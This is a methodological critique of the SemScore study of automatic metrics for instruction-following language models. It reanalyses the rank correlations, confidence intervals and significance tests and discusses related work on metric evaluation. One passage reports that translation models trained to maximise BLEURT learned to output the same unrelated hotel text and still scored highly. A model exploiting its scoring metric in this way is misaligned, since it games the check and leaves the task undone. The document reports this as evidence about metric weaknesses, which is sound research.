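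### The models and the ratings

Wang and colleagues wrote the 252 instructions to cover everyday uses of a language model, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Each instruction has one reference answer written by a person. Wang and colleagues had already used the instructions to test GPT-3 and seven versions of it trained to follow instructions. Aynetdinov and Akbik added GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo, LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 and LLaMA are base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

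People rated each response from A (best) to D. Aynetdinov and Akbik converted the letters to scores from 1 to 4 and averaged them over the 252 instructions for each model. They averaged each metric's scores the same way. A good metric correlates negatively with the human ratings because 1 is the best score, so the paper reports the correlations as absolute values.

The ratings come from two teams. For the original eight models, two of the people who wrote the instructions independently rated every response. They could see the reference but didn't know which model had written the response. Their kappa was 0.58 on the four-level scale and 0.75 when responses were only classed as acceptable (A or B) or not. The published ratings are from one of the two raters. For the four added models, one expert did most of the rating and a second checked a sample, with a kappa of 0.63.

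These kappas measure agreement within each team. They don't show whether one team was stricter than the other, which matters because 32 of the 66 model pairs include one model rated by each team (recalculated).

### How SemScore works

SemScore compares the meaning of two whole texts. A sentence transformer, a language model trained to represent a sentence or passage as one embedding, converts the response and the reference separately. SemScore is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

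SemScore = e(response) · e(reference) / (|e(response)| × |e(reference)|)

Here e(·) is the embedding of a text and |·| is the length of a vector. Aynetdinov and Akbik computed the embeddings with all-mpnet-base-v2, a model trained on a billion sentence pairs.

In one of the paper's examples, the instruction asked for a persuasive social media post inviting people to join a crowdsourcing project. The model's post shared few words with the reference, so its ROUGE-L was only 0.143, but its SemScore was 0.722. The human rating was A.

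Another instruction asked for a Python loop. The reference printed a list of fruit and the response printed the numbers 0 to 9. The response was also rated A, but its SemScore was only 0.49, possibly because the fruit names had a large effect on the reference's embedding. A list of film genres with one too many scored 0.913 but was rated B. A SemScore for a single response is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task.

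Aynetdinov and Akbik also take negative values as a sign of opposite meanings. This is doubtful, because a sentence and its negation are about the same subject and often have similar embeddings.

### The published correlations

The table gives the reported correlations and Kendall's tau recalculated from the ranks printed in the paper. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given the other. The second version of BARTScore had extra training on paraphrases. DiscoScore measures coherence. G-Eval is an LLM judge that rates each response from 1 to 4, and the number in its name indicates which model it uses.

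| Metric | Models | Reported tau | Tau from printed ranks | Discordant pairs | Reported r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 12 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 4 | 0.970 |
| G-Eval-4 | 11, without GPT-4 | 0.855 | 0.818 | 5 | 0.863 |
| G-Eval-3.5 | 11, without gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.855 | ranks not printed | | 0.831 |
| BERTScore | 12 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 5 | 0.944 |
| G-Eval-3.5-instruct | 12 | 0.840 | ranks not printed | | 0.911 |
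| ROUGE-L | 12 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 7 | 0.933 |
| BARTScore | 12 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 7 | 0.621 |
| BARTScore, paraphrase version | 12 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 10 | 0.884 |
| BLEU | 12 | 0.667 | 0.576 | 14 | 0.865 |
| BLEURT | 12 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 17 | 0.485 |
| DiscoScore | 12 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 21 | 0.583 |

With 66 pairs of models, reversing one pair changes tau by 2/66, or 0.03, which is the gap between SemScore and BERTScore. The two metrics disagree on the order of GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. SemScore ranked GPT-4 first, as the human ratings did, while BERTScore ranked text-davinci-003 first.

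The reported tau of 0.667 for BLEU doesn't match its printed ranks, which contain 14 discordant pairs instead of the 11 that this tau requires. The ranks and the correlation may have come from different calculations, because BLEU for a whole dataset differs from the average BLEU of its responses. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain the smaller mismatch for G-Eval-4. BLEU is in ninth place with either tau, but its reported r of 0.865 may also be based on different scores from those used for the ranks.

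Aynetdinov and Akbik left out GPT-4's responses when GPT-4 was the judge (G-Eval-4) and gpt-3.5-turbo's when it was the judge (G-Eval-3.5), so that neither model rated its own work. The correlations therefore cover different sets of models. On the 11 models that G-Eval-4 rated, SemScore and BERTScore both have a tau of 0.855 (recalculated), the same as the reported figure for G-Eval-4. On the 11 that G-Eval-3.5 rated, SemScore has a tau of 0.927, clearly ahead of the judge's 0.855, and BERTScore has 0.891.

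The comparison also gives the judge less information, because the G-Eval prompt contains the instruction, the response and the rating criteria but no reference answer. The paper's statement that every metric it considers needs one is therefore wrong for G-Eval.

Aynetdinov and Akbik also compared SemScore and BERTScore using the same underlying model. When SemScore represented each text by the average of its token embeddings, it had a higher tau than BERTScore (0.870 versus 0.848) but a lower r (0.929 versus 0.944). When it used only the embedding of a special first token, its tau fell to 0.756 and its r to 0.892. Comparing whole texts instead of tokens therefore had no clear advantage in this study, and the choice of embedding mattered at least as much.

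### Which pairs the metrics got wrong

These are the published ranks for SemScore and the four older metrics. "SuperNI" and "T0" are collections of conventional language tasks that Wang and colleagues used to train versions of GPT-3.

| Model | Added in 2024 | Human | SemScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | yes | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
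| text-davinci-003 | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| text-davinci-002 | | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| text-davinci-001 | | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-3, Self-Instruct data | | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Alpaca | yes | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-3, Self-Instruct and SuperNI data | | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-3, SuperNI data | | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-3, T0 data | | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
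| GPT-3 | | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| LLaMA | yes | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 |

SemScore, BERTScore and ROUGE-L each rank the eight original models in the same order as the human raters did, and do the same for the four added models, which a different team rated (tau = 1 for each set, recalculated). All their discordant pairs contain one model from each set.

Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from the human ratings. A difference in strictness alone can't explain SemScore's four errors, because the human ranking places gpt-3.5-turbo higher than SemScore does, but Alpaca and LLaMA lower. A rater who used both ends of the scale more often could produce this pattern. The metrics may also have underrated gpt-3.5-turbo. To separate these explanations, one person would have to rate a sample of responses from all 12 models.

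The high correlations also owe a lot to easy comparisons. The five highest-rated models are all OpenAI's own instruction-following models, and 35 of the 66 pairs compare one of these with one of the other seven. SemScore, BERTScore and ROUGE-L ordered all 35 correctly. Among the top five themselves, the results are very different:

| Metric | Tau, all 12 models | Tau, top five models |
|---|---|---|
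| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.00 |
| BLEU | 0.576 | −1.00 |
| BLEURT | 0.485 | 0.80 |

(All figures are recalculated from the printed ranks.)

BLEU ranked the top five models in exactly the reverse of the human order. Five models make only ten pairs, and six of these compare ratings from different teams, so the figures are rough. But developers usually need to compare models of similar quality, and these figures are closer to that comparison.

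Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found the same problem in summarisation. They argue that including pairs of very different systems makes metrics look better than they are in normal use. In recent papers, new systems improved on earlier ones by 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on average. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the ROUGE-1 ranking had almost no correlation with the human ranking.

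### BLEURT and the two base models

BLEURT gave its highest average score to GPT-3, which was second from last in the human ranking. It also ranked LLaMA seventh, although LLaMA was last according to the raters. These two models account for 15 of BLEURT's 17 discordant pairs. Without them, ten models and 45 pairs remain:

| Metric | Tau with all 12 | Tau without GPT-3 | Tau without GPT-3 and LLaMA |
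|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.485 | 0.745 | 0.911 |
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.891 | 0.867 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.822 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.733 |
| BLEU | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.422 |

(All figures are recalculated from the printed ranks.)

Without the two base models, BLEURT rises from second-last to first among the metrics with printed ranks. The other metrics in the table score slightly lower because they had correctly ranked both base models at the bottom, which made 20 of the 21 removed pairs concordant.

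Aynetdinov and Akbik don't explain BLEURT's result or name the checkpoint they used. They call BLEURT "reference-free", which is probably a slip, since they say elsewhere that all the metrics need a reference. If they did run BLEURT without proper references, we couldn't use its figures to judge the metric.

The base models' responses are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. They let it write up to 1,024 tokens, twice BLEURT's limit for the response and reference combined. The translations BLEURT was trained on contained little text like this.

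In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found evidence that BLEURT can give high scores to text unrelated to the reference. They trained translation models to maximise their score on a chosen metric. With BLEURT as the metric, the English-to-German model learned to produce the same comments about a pleasant hotel for many different inputs. Two nearly identical versions made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations, or 36% (calculated from the published counts). One of them scored 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". During this training, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero.

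This doesn't prove that the same thing happened with GPT-3. The hotel text came from a model trained to exploit BLEURT, and GPT-3 had no such training. Yan and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained with BLEURT on translations into English, the main language of the 252 instructions. Scoring GPT-3's responses against references for other instructions would test this. If the scores stayed high, that would show that BLEURT's scores don't depend on the reference. Cutting the responses to the length of the reference would show whether the excess text caused the high scores.

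### Is it legitimate to leave them out?

One or two outlying systems can largely determine Pearson's r, as the 2019 WMT results showed. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English–German systems in that contest, and every metric had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the ten included the most extreme outlier.

They recommend also reporting the correlation without outliers, and propose a rule for finding them that uses only the human scores:

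1. Find the median human score of all the systems.
2. Find each system's distance from that median, take the median of these distances, and multiply it by 1.483. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
3. Remove any system whose distance from the median is more than 2.5 times the MAD.

By design, the rule does not use the metric's scores. A system that stands out because the metric scored it wrongly is important evidence about the metric and should be kept.

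The printed ranks can't show whether the rule would remove GPT-3 and LLaMA, because ranks don't give the distances between models. The rule might keep both even if they were much worse than the rest. Suppose the 12 average ratings were 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.8 and 3.9 (invented figures). The median is 2.15 and the MAD is 0.89, so the worst model, at 3.9, is only 2.0 MADs from the median and is not removed. The rule works best when most systems are close together, as in a translation contest.

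A better argument for leaving out the base models is that they were never meant to follow instructions. A developer choosing between two instruction-trained models doesn't need a metric that also gives GPT-3's failures low scores, so the correlation over ten models is more relevant to that choice, provided that the same ten are used for every metric.

But the choice to exclude a model should be made before seeing the results. For example, G-Eval-4 ranked Alpaca last of its 11 models, and all five of its discordant pairs involve Alpaca, so its tau would be 1 without Alpaca. That wouldn't prove G-Eval-4 is a perfect metric, because the only reason to exclude Alpaca is that G-Eval-4 misranked it. Removing GPT-3 after seeing BLEURT's ranks is open to the same objection, even though there is an independent reason to remove it.

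There is also the practical objection that faulty training may leave a model producing the same kind of repetitive text as a base model, and a metric that scores such text highly could lead a developer to choose that model. Mathur and colleagues describe a similar case in English to Russian translation, where the metric YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system. Its correlation with human judgements (r) was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. They consider it "not ideal" to report only the correlation without outliers when a metric has wrongly given an outlier a high score.

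BLEURT's figure of 0.911 suggests that it may rank instruction-trained models well, which is worth testing on new models. Its figure of 0.485 is a reason to check for repetitive or irrelevant responses before relying on the metric.

### How uncertain are the correlations?

The study has 252 instructions but only 12 models, and a system-level correlation has one data point for each model. The usual way to estimate a 95% confidence interval for r is the Fisher transformation:

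z = arctanh(r), interval = tanh(z ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

With n = 12, the margin is 1.96/3 = 0.653. For SemScore, z is 2.092, so the limits are tanh(1.439) = 0.89 and tanh(2.745) = 0.99. The intervals for the five metrics are as follows (all calculated from the reported values of r):

| Metric | r | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.970 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| BERTScore | 0.944 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
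| ROUGE-L | 0.933 | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| BLEU | 0.865 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| BLEURT | 0.485 | −0.12 to 0.83 |

BLEURT's interval includes zero, so the 12 models don't establish that its scores are related to the ratings. The sign of r is also uncertain because the paper gives absolute values. An r of −0.485, meaning that better models tended to get lower scores, would appear as 0.485. The ranks show that tau is positive, but one very high score for GPT-3 could still make r negative. BLEURT's r and tau are also identical to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

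These intervals are probably too narrow. The Fisher method assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that the models are independent, but eight of the 12 models are GPT-3 or versions of it, and Alpaca is a version of LLaMA.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested the method on three sets of summaries. They calculated an interval from half the systems and half the documents, then checked whether it contained the correlation for the other half. A 95% interval should contain that correlation about 95% of the time, but the Fisher intervals did so between 72% and 87% of the time.

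### Comparing two metrics

Most of the intervals in the table overlap, but this doesn't mean the metrics are equally good, because all of them were tested on the same models and ratings. If the 12 models happen to be easy to rank, every metric's correlation goes up. The intervals include this shared variation, but much of it cancels out in the difference between two metrics' correlations.

For the same reason, the difference between BLEU's and BLEURT's correlations needs its own test, even though BLEU's interval excludes zero and BLEURT's doesn't. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, point out that one correlation can be significantly above zero and another not, without the difference between them being significant.

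They recommend the Williams test, which takes into account how closely the two metrics agree with each other. Let a and b be the correlations of the two metrics with the human ratings, and c the correlation between the metrics:

t = (a − b) × √[(n − 1)(1 + c)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4]

K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc

Aynetdinov and Akbik didn't publish c, and whether the difference is significant depends on it. With 12 models, the difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above 2.26. The correlations of 0.970 for SemScore and 0.944 for BERTScore are possible only if c is between 0.84 and 0.996. If c is 0.95, t is 1.06 and the difference could easily be chance, but if c is 0.99, t is 2.58 and the difference is significant. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether SemScore's higher r reflects a real advantage.

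The comparison of SemScore and BLEU comes out differently. Here c must be between 0.72 and 0.96, and t is at least 2.3 for every value in this range. The difference is therefore significant whatever c is, although the two confidence intervals overlap. This is still only moderate evidence, because t is close to the threshold at its lowest, the study made many comparisons, and there are doubts about BLEU's published figures. (All values of t are calculated from the reported correlations.)

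The Williams test is less useful when correlations are low. In the 2021 study, Deutsch and colleagues applied it to 231 pairs of German–English translation metrics whose correlations with human scores averaged 0.9, and 81 pairs differed significantly. When they shifted the average correlation to 0.6, three did. Like the Fisher method, the Williams test assumes that scores are normally distributed.

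A paired bootstrap avoids that assumption, but it needs the scores of the individual responses. For the SemScore study, it would work like this:

1. Draw 252 instructions at random from the original 252, allowing repeats, and draw 12 models in the same way.
2. Calculate both metrics' correlations with the human ratings on this new sample, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences are all above zero, the first metric is probably better.

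Drawing only new instructions shows how the result might change with other instructions and the same 12 models. Estimating how it might change with new models requires drawing models too. In the tests with summaries, intervals that allowed only for new documents contained the correlation for the other half 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% for intervals that allowed for new models as well.

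A bootstrap that draws 12 models from 12 with repeats includes fewer than eight different models on average, so its results would vary widely. The study would need more models, not more instructions, to solve this. Deutsch and colleagues found that a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two metrics' scores after putting them on a common scale, was better at detecting real differences than the bootstrap or the Williams test.

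### Results by type of task

An appendix to the paper breaks the results down into 15 groups of instructions, named after websites and applications such as Gmail, Netflix and Leetcode. Aynetdinov and Akbik conclude that SemScore compares favourably overall. This is weak evidence, because the breakdown covers only four models (GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo, Alpaca and LLaMA) and some groups may have as few as six instructions.

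With four models and no ties, the absolute value of tau can only be 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. The table also contains 0.183, 0.548 and 0.913, which are values of tau-b when one pair is tied (for example, 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.913). If two models in a group have the same human rating, a metric without ties can score at most 0.913. A difference between 0.913 and 1 may therefore come from a tie in the human ratings rather than from the quality of the metric.

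The appendix almost certainly gives absolute correlations, as the main results do, so a metric that ranked the four models in exactly the wrong order would get a perfect 1. None of the appendix's 135 correlations is negative, which would be very surprising if they had kept their signs. BLEU's tau for these four models over the whole dataset is 0 (recalculated from the printed ranks), so if some groups are above zero, others should be below it.

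Absolute values also make chance results look better. If a metric ordered four models at random, its tau would average 0, but the absolute value would average 0.39, and it would be 0.667 or more a third of the time. These are the averages over the 15 groups (recalculated):

| Metric | Average over 15 groups |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.87 |
| SemScore | 0.85 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.73 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| BLEURT | 0.44 |

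BERTScore is slightly ahead of SemScore here. The two have the same value in 13 of the groups. BERTScore does better on the Overleaf instructions and SemScore on the Twitter ones.

BLEURT's average is close to what random ordering would produce. BLEU's isn't impressive either, since a metric that always put LLaMA last and ordered the other three models at random would have an average tau of 0.5. G-Eval-4's average of 0.31 is lower than BLEU's, but without GPT-4 it ranked only three models. It placed Alpaca below LLaMA over the whole dataset, and with three models a single reversed pair reduces tau to 0.333.

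## What averaging over a dataset hides

SemScore's correlation of 0.970 compares averages over 252 instructions. A metric can reach a figure like that even if it often gives the worse of two responses to the same instruction the higher score. In this invented example, people prefer system A to system B on all three instructions:

| | Metric, A | Metric, B | Higher metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
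| Instruction 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| Instruction 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
| Instruction 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| Mean score | 0.47 | 0.32 | A |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 1.67 | 1.33 | B |

The metric's scores conflict with human judgements on two of the three instructions. A still has the higher mean score, which matches the overall human preference, because its lead of 0.60 on instruction 1 outweighs its deficits of 0.05 and 0.10 on the others. B has the better mean rank because each instruction then counts equally, regardless of the size of the gap.

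Which average is better depends on why A scored 0.90. If A answered correctly and B didn't, the large gap is useful information that is lost when scores are converted to ranks. But the gap is luck if A happened to use the same phrase as the reference.

Mean scores also give more weight to the kinds of instruction on which metric scores vary most. Suppose system A leads by 0.30 on each of 20 translation requests, and system B leads on each of 80 open-ended requests, but by only 0.05 because hardly any response resembles the reference. A's mean is 0.02 higher, although B scored higher on 80 of the 100 instructions. Reporting the number of instructions each system won, alongside the mean, would reveal this.

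### Why averages agree better than single responses

Suppose that the metric score x and the human rating z of system i's response to instruction j are

xᵢⱼ = sᵢ + eᵢⱼ

zᵢⱼ = sᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the system's general quality, which raises or lowers both scores. The residuals e and u cover everything else, such as a lucky match with the reference or a rater's taste. Let s have variance 0.05 across systems and each residual have variance 0.95, with the residuals independent of s and of each other.

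The two scores have only s in common, so their covariance is 0.05. Each has a total variance of 1, and the correlation over single responses is therefore 0.05. Averaging over n instructions leaves s unchanged but divides the variance of the residuals by n:

r = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/n)

| Instructions averaged | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.72 |
| 252 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

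If the scores are also normally distributed, the metric and the raters rank 88% of pairs of systems in the same order when scores are averaged over 252 instructions. They agree only 52% of the time on two systems' responses to a single instruction, barely better than chance. The correlation is zero among one system's responses, so the metric would be useless for finding that system's bad answers.

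Under these assumptions, a correlation of only 0.11 across individual responses would be enough to produce SemScore's 0.970. The true figure could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the published averages.

### Errors that don't average out

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the residuals are independent from one instruction to the next. If the 252 instructions were really 63 groups of four near-duplicates, with the same residuals within each group, the correlation would be 0.77 instead of 0.93. The calculation also assumes that the systems differ enough in quality. If the variance between systems were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the correlation would be 0.57.

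The most important assumption is that the metric has no bias for or against particular systems. Suppose that it also gives higher scores to long responses, that some systems usually write more than others, and that length is unrelated to quality. Averaging preserves this bias just as it preserves quality, because a system's length bias is the same on every instruction. If the bias has a variance of 0.05 and the variance of the metric's residual is reduced to 0.90, keeping the total at 1, the correlation over single responses is still 0.05. Over 252 instructions, however, it is now 0.67, and adding more instructions cannot raise it above 0.71.

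Averaging can also make a metric more consistently wrong. If the metric penalised exactly what people valued, a correlation of −0.05 over single responses would become −0.93 when averaged over 252 instructions. If raters preferred long responses and the metric also scored them higher, the correlation would rise even though the metric was no better at detecting quality.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much of the error of real metrics is bias. They counted how often a metric and the human ratings disagreed about which of two systems was better, using 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarisation systems. They then resampled the data to estimate how many of these disagreements would remain with unlimited test data and noise-free ratings.

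| Metric | Task | Pairs in the wrong order | Estimate with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Translation | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| BLEURT (2019 systems only) | Translation | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| BLEU | Translation | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| ROUGE-4 | Summarisation | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| BERTScore | Summarisation | 33.0% | 33.8% |

Most of the errors were due to bias, so a larger test set would have corrected few of them. (BERTScore's error on summaries rises slightly because random variation had sometimes reversed a wrong answer.)

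Wei and Jia define quality as the average of infinitely many human judgements, so human ratings have no bias by definition, but a small sample of them varies a lot. A metric's scores vary less, so a metric with a small bias can pick the better of two systems more often than a small human evaluation can. They found this in translation when there were few human judgements or when the two systems were close in quality. They also mention a pair of systems in the 2020 WMT contest on which most metrics disagreed with the first human evaluation. When the organisers repeated the evaluation, the new results supported the metrics.

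### Agreement that comes from the instructions

A pooled correlation, which compares all individual responses at once, can be high even when a metric doesn't separate good responses from bad ones to the same instruction. Some instructions are harder than others, and a metric can correlate with human ratings by scoring responses to the harder ones lower.

Suppose each instruction shifts the metric score and the human rating by the same amount, this shift has a variance of 0.30 across instructions, and the remaining variance of 0.70 in each measure is independent noise. The pooled correlation is then 0.30, but the correlation among responses to the same instruction is zero. The system-level correlation is also zero on average, because every system answers the same instructions and so the shifts change all their averages equally.

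Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* with "sentinel metrics", which lack information needed to judge a translation properly. They trained one sentinel on human ratings from earlier WMT contests but gave it only the source sentences, not the translations. From those ratings it could learn, for example, that long sentences tend to get worse translations.

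This sentinel ranked fourth by pooled Pearson correlation on Chinese-to-English translations from 2023, ahead of BLEURT (tenth), BERTScore (fourteenth) and BLEU (nineteenth). Metrics whose results did not differ significantly could share a rank. When Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same sentence, the sentinel fell to last place, as it should, because it gives all of them the same score.

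DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, report the correlations for English-to-German translations from 2024:

| Metric | Pooled r | Item-level r |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.306 | 0.298 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 0.262 | 0.000 |
| BERTScore | 0.201 | 0.229 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 |

A sentinel metric that was not given the translation had a higher pooled correlation with human judgements than both BLEU and BERTScore. The sentinel given only the translation beat them at item level too. It can detect clumsy German but cannot check whether the meaning is right.

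Metrics trained on human ratings may use the same shortcuts. Perrella and colleagues found that XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the best translation metrics of 2023, correlated at 0.750 with the source-only sentinel but only 0.650 with human ratings. It almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although raters had judged many of these perfect or nearly so. BLEURT was also trained on human ratings, unlike BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. The pooled correlations of those three can still rise if hard instructions lead to both lower ratings and responses less like the reference.

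Mixing types of task can also make a pooled correlation too low, as in the earlier example with translations and weekend plans.

It can distort averages too if systems answer different mixtures of tasks, as they do when the responses come from user logs. In this invented example, each system has answered 100 requests, and B has the higher metric score on both types:

| System | Translation requests | Mean score | Open-ended requests | Mean score | Overall mean |
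|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| B | 20 | 0.65 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

A has the higher overall mean only because it received more translation requests. If people also preferred B on both types, the metric would look wrong only because A and B received different mixes of requests. Averaging within each type and then weighting the types equally gives the correct order (0.43 for B and 0.38 for A).

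### Two studies that measured both levels

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026) tested nine models in the role of air traffic controller, using the transcript of a real flight over San Francisco Bay. Different prompts and repeated runs produced 19,440 replies, and the metrics compared each one with what the real controller had said. The language model GPT-5.5 rated 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5, and a human expert rated 180 of those 4,500.

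The table shows Pearson correlations with the overall rating, first over single replies and then over the nine models' averages. BLEU-1 counts only single words. The embedding metric, like SemScore, compares one embedding of each whole reply, but it uses a different embedding model.

| Metric | GPT-5.5, single replies | GPT-5.5, model averages | Expert, single replies | Expert, model averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
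| ROUGE-L | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

All six correlations were higher for averages than for single replies. Embedding similarity had almost no correlation with GPT-5.5's ratings of single replies, but the correlation was 0.67 for averages.

Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend ROUGE-L for choosing between models, mainly because its ranking of the nine models closely matched GPT-5.5's. The evidence from the human ratings is weaker. With nine models, the approximate 95% interval for ROUGE-L's correlation of 0.73 with those ratings runs from 0.13 to 0.94, and BLEU-1's runs from −0.56 to 0.75 (both calculated with the Fisher method).

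The choice of replies also affects these figures. GPT-5.5 rated only the 25 replies from each combination of model and settings that were most similar to the real controller's. The researchers then gave the expert 20 replies per model, of which GPT-5.5 had rated ten highly, five as middling and five poorly. Using the same mixture for every model removes much of the difference between the models' averages, which a correlation of averages depends on. This may be why the agreement between GPT-5.5 and the expert didn't rise with averaging (r was 0.71 for single replies and 0.69 for model averages). The expert could also see GPT-5.5's ratings, which probably increased their agreement.

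Two replies from the model Gemma-2-9B both had a ROUGE-L of 0.39, and GPT-5.5 gave both a 1, but the expert gave one a 5 and the other a 2. The reply rated 5 told the pilot to stay at or below 1,500 feet, and the reply rated 2 told an aircraft in the air to taxi.

*HELM Instruct* found a similar gap between levels for an LLM judge. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and two pools of paid workers rate responses to instructions from seven datasets, which they call scenarios. They then correlated GPT-4's ratings with those of each pool:

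| Pool of workers | Single responses | Scenario averages |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Scale | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 approximates human raters fairly well over hundreds of examples but is less reliable on individual examples. GPT-4 agreed less with the Scale workers on single responses but more with them on averages, so correlation at one level doesn't predict correlation at the other. This could happen if the workers' ratings were noisy, because averaging removes noise.

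These averages also differ from system-level scores. If all raters give lower ratings in a scenario with harder instructions, their scenario averages will correlate even if they disagree about which model is best. The 2024 study tested an early version of GPT-4, so its figures are weak evidence about current judges.

### Comparing responses to the same instruction

Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping translations by their source sentence before calculating correlations. For instructions, the equivalent is the item-level correlation, which removes the effect of difficulty but does not show whether a score of 0.6 means the same thing on two instructions. The organisers of the 2021 WMT contest used pooled correlations because they thought any grouping would give only a partial picture.

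Item-level correlations are also noisy when there are few systems, and they give trivial differences as much weight as large ones. Suppose three systems answer two instructions (the numbers are invented):

| | Human ratings | Metric scores | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 5.0, 5.0, 4.9 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | −0.87 |
| Instruction 2 | 1.0, 3.0, 5.0 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 1.00 |

The average is only 0.07, although the metric is wrong only about a tenth of a rating point on instruction 1.

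DiIanni and Deutsch propose Pairwise Difference Pearson to deal with this. It takes the difference in human rating and the difference in metric score for every pair of responses to the same instruction, then calculates one Pearson correlation over all the differences. If every instruction has the same number of responses, this gives the same result as subtracting each instruction's mean from its scores and calculating the pooled correlation. In the example, the result is 0.99 because the large differences on instruction 2 dominate.

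DiIanni and Deutsch tested the method on 2023 English-to-German translations that people had annotated in three rounds, treating the second and third rounds as if they were metrics. These rounds ranked first and second under Pairwise Difference Pearson, ahead of every automatic metric, but fifth and eighth under pairwise accuracy. On the 2024 translations in the earlier table, the sentinel that uses only the translation fell to 0.223 under Pairwise Difference Pearson, below BERTScore at 0.241 but still above BLEU at 0.151.

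A single extreme score can distort the result, as with any Pearson correlation. The method also assumes that all raters use the scale the same way. If one rater's scores range from 1 to 5 and another's from 3 to 4, the first rater has much more influence.

### Comparing systems of similar quality

Item-level correlations don't answer a developer's question about which of two models is better overall. In their 2022 study of summaries, Deutsch and colleagues kept the system-level correlation but calculated it only on pairs of systems with similar metric scores. These are Kendall taus on two datasets:

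| Metric and dataset | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Close pairs are those less than 0.5 points apart for ROUGE-1 and the closest 20% for BERTScore. BERTScore was still somewhat useful on these pairs.

This restriction leaves very little data. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, so the closest 20% are only 24 pairs. The human ranking is also least certain for these pairs. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that two human rankings based on different samples of 100 documents would have a tau of about 0.80 to 0.85 with each other. A tau in that range means that 9 to 12 of the 120 pairs would change order, and most of them would presumably be close ones. Some of ROUGE-1's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human ranking. Each metric's own scores also determine which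 pairs are close, so two metrics may be tested on different pairs.

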